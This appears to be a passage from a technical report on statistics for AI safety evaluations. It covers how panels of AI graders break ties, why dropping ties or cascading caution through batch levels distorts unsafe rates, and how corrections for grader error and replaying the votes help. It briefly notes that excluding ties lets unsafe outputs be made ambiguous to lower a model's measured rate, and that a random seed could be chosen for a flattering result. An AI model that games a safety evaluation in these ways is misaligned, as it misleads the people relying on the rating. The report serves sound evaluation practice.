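Combining different kinds of grader can make a majority more useful. Hossain and colleagues got their most accurate majorities by mixing leading commercial models with open-weight ones. Panel verdicts can also be very stable, but mistakes that the judges share can be just as stable. When Shaik and colleagues had their three judges grade the same answers repeatedly, the overall scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.2 percentage points.

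## Which ways of combining verdicts avoid the bias, and what does each cost?

A tester gives 100 outputs to a panel of four graders. The panel finds 80 safe and 10 unsafe, and splits 2–2 on the other 10. The unsafe rate depends on how the tester handles those 10 ties.

| What the tester does with the ties | Calculation | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as safe | 10/100 | 10% |
| Counts them as unsafe | 20/100 | 20% |
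| Counts each as half unsafe | 15/100 | 15% |
| Drops them | 10/90 | 11.1% |

Dropping the ties favours whichever label is already ahead, even though it gives the ties to neither label. It produces the same rate as assuming that tied outputs are unsafe as often as the rest, one time in nine, which is an odd assumption for outputs that half the graders called unsafe. If half the ties are really unsafe, the true rate is 15%, and dropping them understates it by almost four points. On the same assumption, for a model with 80 unsafe outputs, 10 safe and 10 tied, dropping the ties overstates the rate, giving 88.9% instead of 85%.

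Excluding ties also rewards developers for making unsafe outputs ambiguous. If a developer makes five of the ten unsafe outputs ambiguous enough to split the panel, the unsafe rate falls from 10/90, or 11.1%, to 5/85, or 5.9%. If each tie counts as half unsafe, the rate falls only from 15% to 12.5%.

In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two AI models label images for a safety dataset and discarded every image on which the models disagreed. That is reasonable for training data, but an unsafe rate computed from the remaining images would describe only images that are easy to label.

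A tester who drops outputs should at least publish how many. Inspect leaves unscored outputs out of its rates but records their number. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, it counts them after combining repeated runs. If a sample is run twice, and one run is correct while the other has no verdict, the default average gives the sample full marks and counts it as scored. Letta's *Understanding results* describes a tool that reports two averages, one over completed samples and one that counts errors as zero. In its example they are 0.90 and 0.85, so the reader can see how much the missing samples affect the average.

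### Passing up counts

The most complete remedy is to pass up each batch's count, such as "2 unsafe out of 4", instead of a verdict, and add the counts at the next level. In the opening case, the batch counts are 2, 2, 1 and 0, so the total is 5 unsafe out of 16 however the tester sorts the outputs into batches. Adding counts preserves the margins, and a tie rule can matter only at the final cut-off.

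This takes almost no computing. Each group has to report its size as well as its count, because averaging the rates of groups of different sizes gives outputs in small groups too much weight. The main drawback is that somebody has to choose and defend a cut-off for turning the rate into a decision.

A single average can also hide severe failures. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge rate test conversations from 0, a critical failure, to 4, and rescaled the average to 0–100. On a test of eight scenarios, a model with seven perfect conversations and one critical failure would score 87.5, and so would a model with four 4s and four 3s. They therefore report the share of critical failures separately, which would be 12.5% for the first model and zero for the second. When they compared two models for a Norwegian public agency, which model was safer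 depended on the subject and on which of these measures they used.

### Odd groups and coin flips

Groups with an odd number of graders can't tie as long as every vote arrives. They can also cost less. Four equally good graders with a coin flip for ties return the same verdicts, on average, as three graders, so a tester who needs only a majority verdict can drop the fourth and save a quarter of the cost. But the tester then loses the 2–2 splits, which show which outputs are doubtful. Odd groups also still discard the margin of each vote, and rare failures can still disappear over several levels.

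Random tie-breaking suits testers who already have an even panel and need a label for every output. Snorkel, a software library for labelling training data, can abstain on a tie, choose at random, or choose with a hash. According to its documentation, repeated runs can differ slightly under true randomness. Snorkel AI's commercial tool makes a random choice with a predetermined seed, so repeating a run gives the same answer. A tester who uses a seed should fix it before grading, because otherwise they could try several and keep the one with the most flattering result.

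In the example with ten ties, coin flips give an unsafe rate of 15% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. With 1,000 ties among 10,000 outputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.16 points. But the label on any one tied output is still a guess, no matter how many outputs the tester grades. If only the rate matters, counting each tie as half an unsafe output gives the same average without the noise.

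### An "unresolved" label

A tied group can also pass "unresolved" to the next level, which then needs a rule for handling it. Under a strict rule, a label wins only with more than half of all the votes, including unresolved ones. Under a looser rule, unresolved groups are dropped and the larger side wins. The results below are for the earlier test of 64 outputs, grouped in fours over three levels, at an unsafe rate of 40%.

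| Rule for tied groups | Safe | Unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to unsafe | 7% | 93% | – |
| Ties to safe | 99.997% | 0.003% | – |
| Coin flips | 80% | 20% | – |
| Unresolved, strict rule | 7% | 0.003% | 93% |
| Unresolved, tied groups drop out | 87% | 4% | 9% |

The strict rule returns "safe" only if the model would pass with every tie counted as unsafe, and "unsafe" only if it would fail with every tie counted as safe. In the other 93% of gradings, the verdict depends on how ties are counted, so the rule returns neither. This shows how often the tie rule matters, but a tester who needs a verdict will rarely get one.

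The looser rule does much better and comes close to a flat majority vote, which returns "unsafe" about 4% of the time. A batch with two safe and two unsafe outputs adds nothing to either side's lead, so it is right to leave it out of a majority vote, whereas a coin flip would turn it into a full vote for one side. Dropping a tied output from an unsafe rate is different because it changes the denominator. The looser rule still discards the size of each batch's majority, and it is no better than other majority votes at detecting rare failures.

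### Sending ties to a person

Human review makes sense for panels, where a person can settle whether a disputed output is unsafe, but not for batches, because a batch with two safe and two unsafe outputs contains no dispute.

The number of outputs people must read depends on how often the panel ties. In the example it is ten, but for a panel like Han and Takahashi's it would be about 17,000, and some of them would be unpleasant or dangerous to read. People also disagree with one another and with the labels. When annotators compared 500 pairs of examples that Wang and colleagues had assigned the same risk level, they found the risk equal in only 67.6%.

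A bigger problem is that reviewers who see only ties never see the outputs on which the whole panel is wrong. Suppose five of the ten ties are unsafe, and so are four of the 80 outputs that the panel called safe. Reviewing only the ties gives an unsafe rate of 15%, but the true rate is 19%. The tester should therefore also have people review a random sample of the outputs on which the graders agreed. This requires more human review, but the tester can use the same sample to estimate how often the panel makes each kind of error, which the correction below requires.

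### Medians and graded scales

*FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark about industrial robots, has three AI judges score each free-form answer as 0, 0.5 or 1, and uses the median. All three judges agreed on 87.5% of 6,617 answers, and two of the three agreed on another 11.9%. On the remaining 0.6%, about 40 answers, each judge gave a different score, so a majority vote would have no winner, but the median is 0.5.

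The median also limits the influence of one unusually strict or lenient judge. Scores of 0, 0 and 1 have a median of 0 and a mean of one third. In safety grading this can be a drawback, since the judge who disagrees may be the only one who noticed the problem.

With two labels and an odd panel, the median is the majority verdict. Taking medians of medians over several levels brings back the drift, even when scores can take more than two values. The median of an odd group is at least 0.5 exactly when most of its scores are, so the share of results at or above 0.5 changes from level to level just as it does in a majority vote.

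Wang and colleagues kept more of the disagreement between models. They graded requests and responses with three safety models. One model had three possible answers and the other two had two each, which gives 12 combinations. They sorted these combinations into five levels, from "safe core" through "boundary uncertain" to "unsafe core", and used data with known labels to check that the share of unsafe examples rose with each level.

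But when they needed two labels to compare their models with others, they counted "boundary uncertain" as unsafe, so they still needed a tie rule. If their 2,000 test requests are spread evenly over the five levels, counting the 400 in the middle as unsafe instead of safe raises the unsafe share from 40% to 60%. Finer scales are also harder to agree on. The five-level labels matched the most common human answer on 52.5% of 600 examples, and came within one level on 83.8%.

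### When to lean towards "unsafe"

A tester can use any of these remedies and still treat one error as worse than the other. Failing to flag instructions for a weapon may do far more harm than flagging a harmless recipe. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard rule, which is to choose the label with the lower expected loss. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment even if it is probably legitimate.

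Let p be the probability that an output is unsafe, c_miss the cost of calling an unsafe output safe, and c_alarm the cost of calling a safe output unsafe. Correct verdicts cost nothing. Calling the output safe then has an expected cost of p × c_miss, and calling it unsafe has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_alarm. "Unsafe" is at least as good when

(1 − p) × c_alarm ≤ p × c_miss,

which rearranges to

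p ≥ c_alarm / (c_alarm + c_miss).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Only the ratio matters, so the tester does not have to measure how bad either error is on its own.

The cut-off applies to the probability that an output is unsafe, not to the share of votes. Suppose 5% of outputs are unsafe, and four independent graders each have a false-unsafe rate of 5% and a false-safe rate of 10%. A 2–2 split has a probability of 6 × 0.9² × 0.1² = 4.9% for an unsafe output and 6 × 0.05² × 0.95² = 1.4% for a safe one. Since safe outputs are 19 times as common, a tied output is unsafe only about 16% of the time. With a cut-off of 10%, ties should count as unsafe. If a miss were only four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off would be 20% and ties should count as safe. So a fixed tie rule can be right, but to choose it the tester needs to know the error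 rates and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the graders' errors are correlated, the tester has to estimate how often tied outputs are unsafe from outputs that people have checked.

The same formula can set a limit on the unsafe rate of a whole model. If c_miss is the harm from each unsafe output of a released model, and c_alarm is the loss from each safe output that users miss when the model is blocked, then blocking the model is at least as good as releasing it once the unsafe rate reaches 10%.

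### Is caution at every level safer?

Building the same caution into every level makes the final degree of caution depend on batch size and the number of levels, so it can come out far too high or far too low. The argument for doing so is that higher levels can't correct a mistake made lower down.

Suppose we split 1,000 outputs into batches of ten and the batches into groups of ten, and count a verdict as unsafe at every level when at least 10% of the votes are unsafe. One unsafe output then fails its batch, which fails its group, which fails the model. This lowers the effective limit from 10% to one output in 1,000, so a model with a 1% unsafe rate fails almost every time.

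The opposite happens with groups of four when ties count as unsafe. The next table compares three levels of these groups with a single count, under which the model fails if at least 10% of the 64 outputs (seven or more) are unsafe.

| True unsafe rate | Fails, ties to unsafe at three levels | Fails, one 10% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0008% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.14% | 46% |
| 20% | 11% | 98% |
| 40% | 93% | 100% |

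A model with an unsafe rate of 20%, twice the limit, passes 89% of the time under the procedure that resolves ties as "unsafe" at every level, and 2% of the time under the single cut-off. The repeated tie rule is cautious only for models with an unsafe rate above its tipping point of 23%. Below that point, adding levels makes a model more likely to pass.

A verdict has consequences only when somebody acts on it, and usually nobody acts on the verdict for an intermediate batch. The tester should therefore pass counts or probabilities up and apply the cut-off once, at the final decision. If a lower level leads to an action of its own, such as switching off one feature of a product, that action should have its own cut-off because it has its own consequences, but the level above should still receive the counts or probabilities.

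### Correcting for known grader errors

Counts are only as good as the graders behind them. If a tester knows how often the graders make each error, a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening can correct the rate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by rearranging the equation that earlier gave AILuminate's measured rates. If o is the observed rate, f the false-unsafe rate and m the false-safe rate, the true unsafe rate is

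u = (o − f) / (1 − f − m).

If graders flag 8% of outputs, with a false-unsafe rate of 5% and a false-safe rate of 10%, the corrected rate of unsafe outputs is 0.03/0.85, or about 3.5%, and more than half of the flagged outputs are false alarms.

The correction can also remove the effect of a panel's tie rule, because a panel with a tie rule is in effect one grader with its own error rates. For the four graders above, counting ties as unsafe gives the panel f = 1.40% and m = 0.37%, while counting them as safe gives f = 0.05% and m = 5.23%. When 5% of outputs are unsafe, the panel marks 6.3% of outputs as unsafe under the first rule and 4.8% under the second. Correcting each figure with the matching error rates gives 5%. The correction works for a rate based on many panel verdicts, but it cannot recover a rate from the single verdict at the top of a hierarchy.

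The correction requires human labels, and the tester may need many of them. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive on rapid HIV tests, and the correction lowers this to 2.4%. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the false-positive rate came from only 32 people without HIV.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to AI judges and shows how to divide a labelling budget between safe and unsafe outputs. Its variance formula, without the small-sample adjustments, gives a rough estimate of the budget needed here. Suppose the 8% comes from 1,000 outputs, and people have checked 200 safe outputs and 50 unsafe ones to measure the graders' errors. The 95% interval around 3.5% then runs from zero to about 7.5%. With 2,000 checked safe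 outputs, it runs from about 1.2% to 5.8%. For a model that is mostly safe, nearly all the labels should go to safe outputs, because false alarms are the main source of uncertainty.

The formula fails if f + m = 1, because the denominator is zero. The grader then flags safe and unsafe outputs at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information. When f + m is close to 1, small errors in f or m produce large errors in the result. The formula can also give impossible answers. An observed rate of 3% with f = 5% gives −2.4%, which means the tester drew an unlucky sample or has the wrong error rates.

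A judge's error rates can be wrong for one model if they were measured on another model's outputs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Mistral Large to judge answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so using shared error rates made the comparison less accurate than no correction.

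Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimate close to zero, but with an interval more than 100 points wide. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the rate in a sample that people have labelled, then adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rates on the full test and on that sample. When the judge is poor, the fraction is small, so the result depends mostly on the human labels. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. The test used exam questions, but safety graders could just as easily find one model's style harder to judge than another's. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, and making a weaker claim when those rates are high or differ between models.

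### Replaying the votes

Anyone who has the individual votes can check how much a rating depends on the way the tester combined them. The check needs no new outputs and no new grading:

1. Keep every grader's vote on every output, and mark missing votes as missing. In Inspect, the `collect` setting does this.
2. Compute the unsafe rate with ties counted as safe, as unsafe and as half, and with ties dropped. The first two figures are the lowest and highest that any tie rule can give.
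3. If the rating uses batches, recompute the final verdict under each tie rule, first with the original batches and then with 1,000 random ones.
4. Publish the range, along with the number of ties and missing votes.

With 1,000 random batchings, the estimated share of "unsafe" verdicts has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. A tester can run them on a laptop.

UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains how to regrade a saved Inspect log with different graders without regenerating the outputs. By default, the new scores appear next to the old ones. Regrading shows how far the rating depends on the choice of grader, though it requires new calls to the graders if they are AI models. UK AISI's *inspect log* lists commands that exclude chosen samples from a finished log's results or score them as empty attempts, so a tester can see how dropping them changes the results.

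In the replay of the opening case's 16 outputs, the model fails in 46% of random batchings if ties count as unsafe, and in none if they count as safe. These figures show that the verdict came from the procedure. The share of unsafe outputs, 5 out of 16 or 31%, is the same in every batching and exceeds a 10% limit under any tie rule.

The 100 outputs at the start of this section have a range of 10% to 20%. If the limit is 25%, the model passes however the tester breaks the ties. If the limit is 12%, the result depends on how the ties are broken, and the tester should have people read the ten tied outputs before announcing it.
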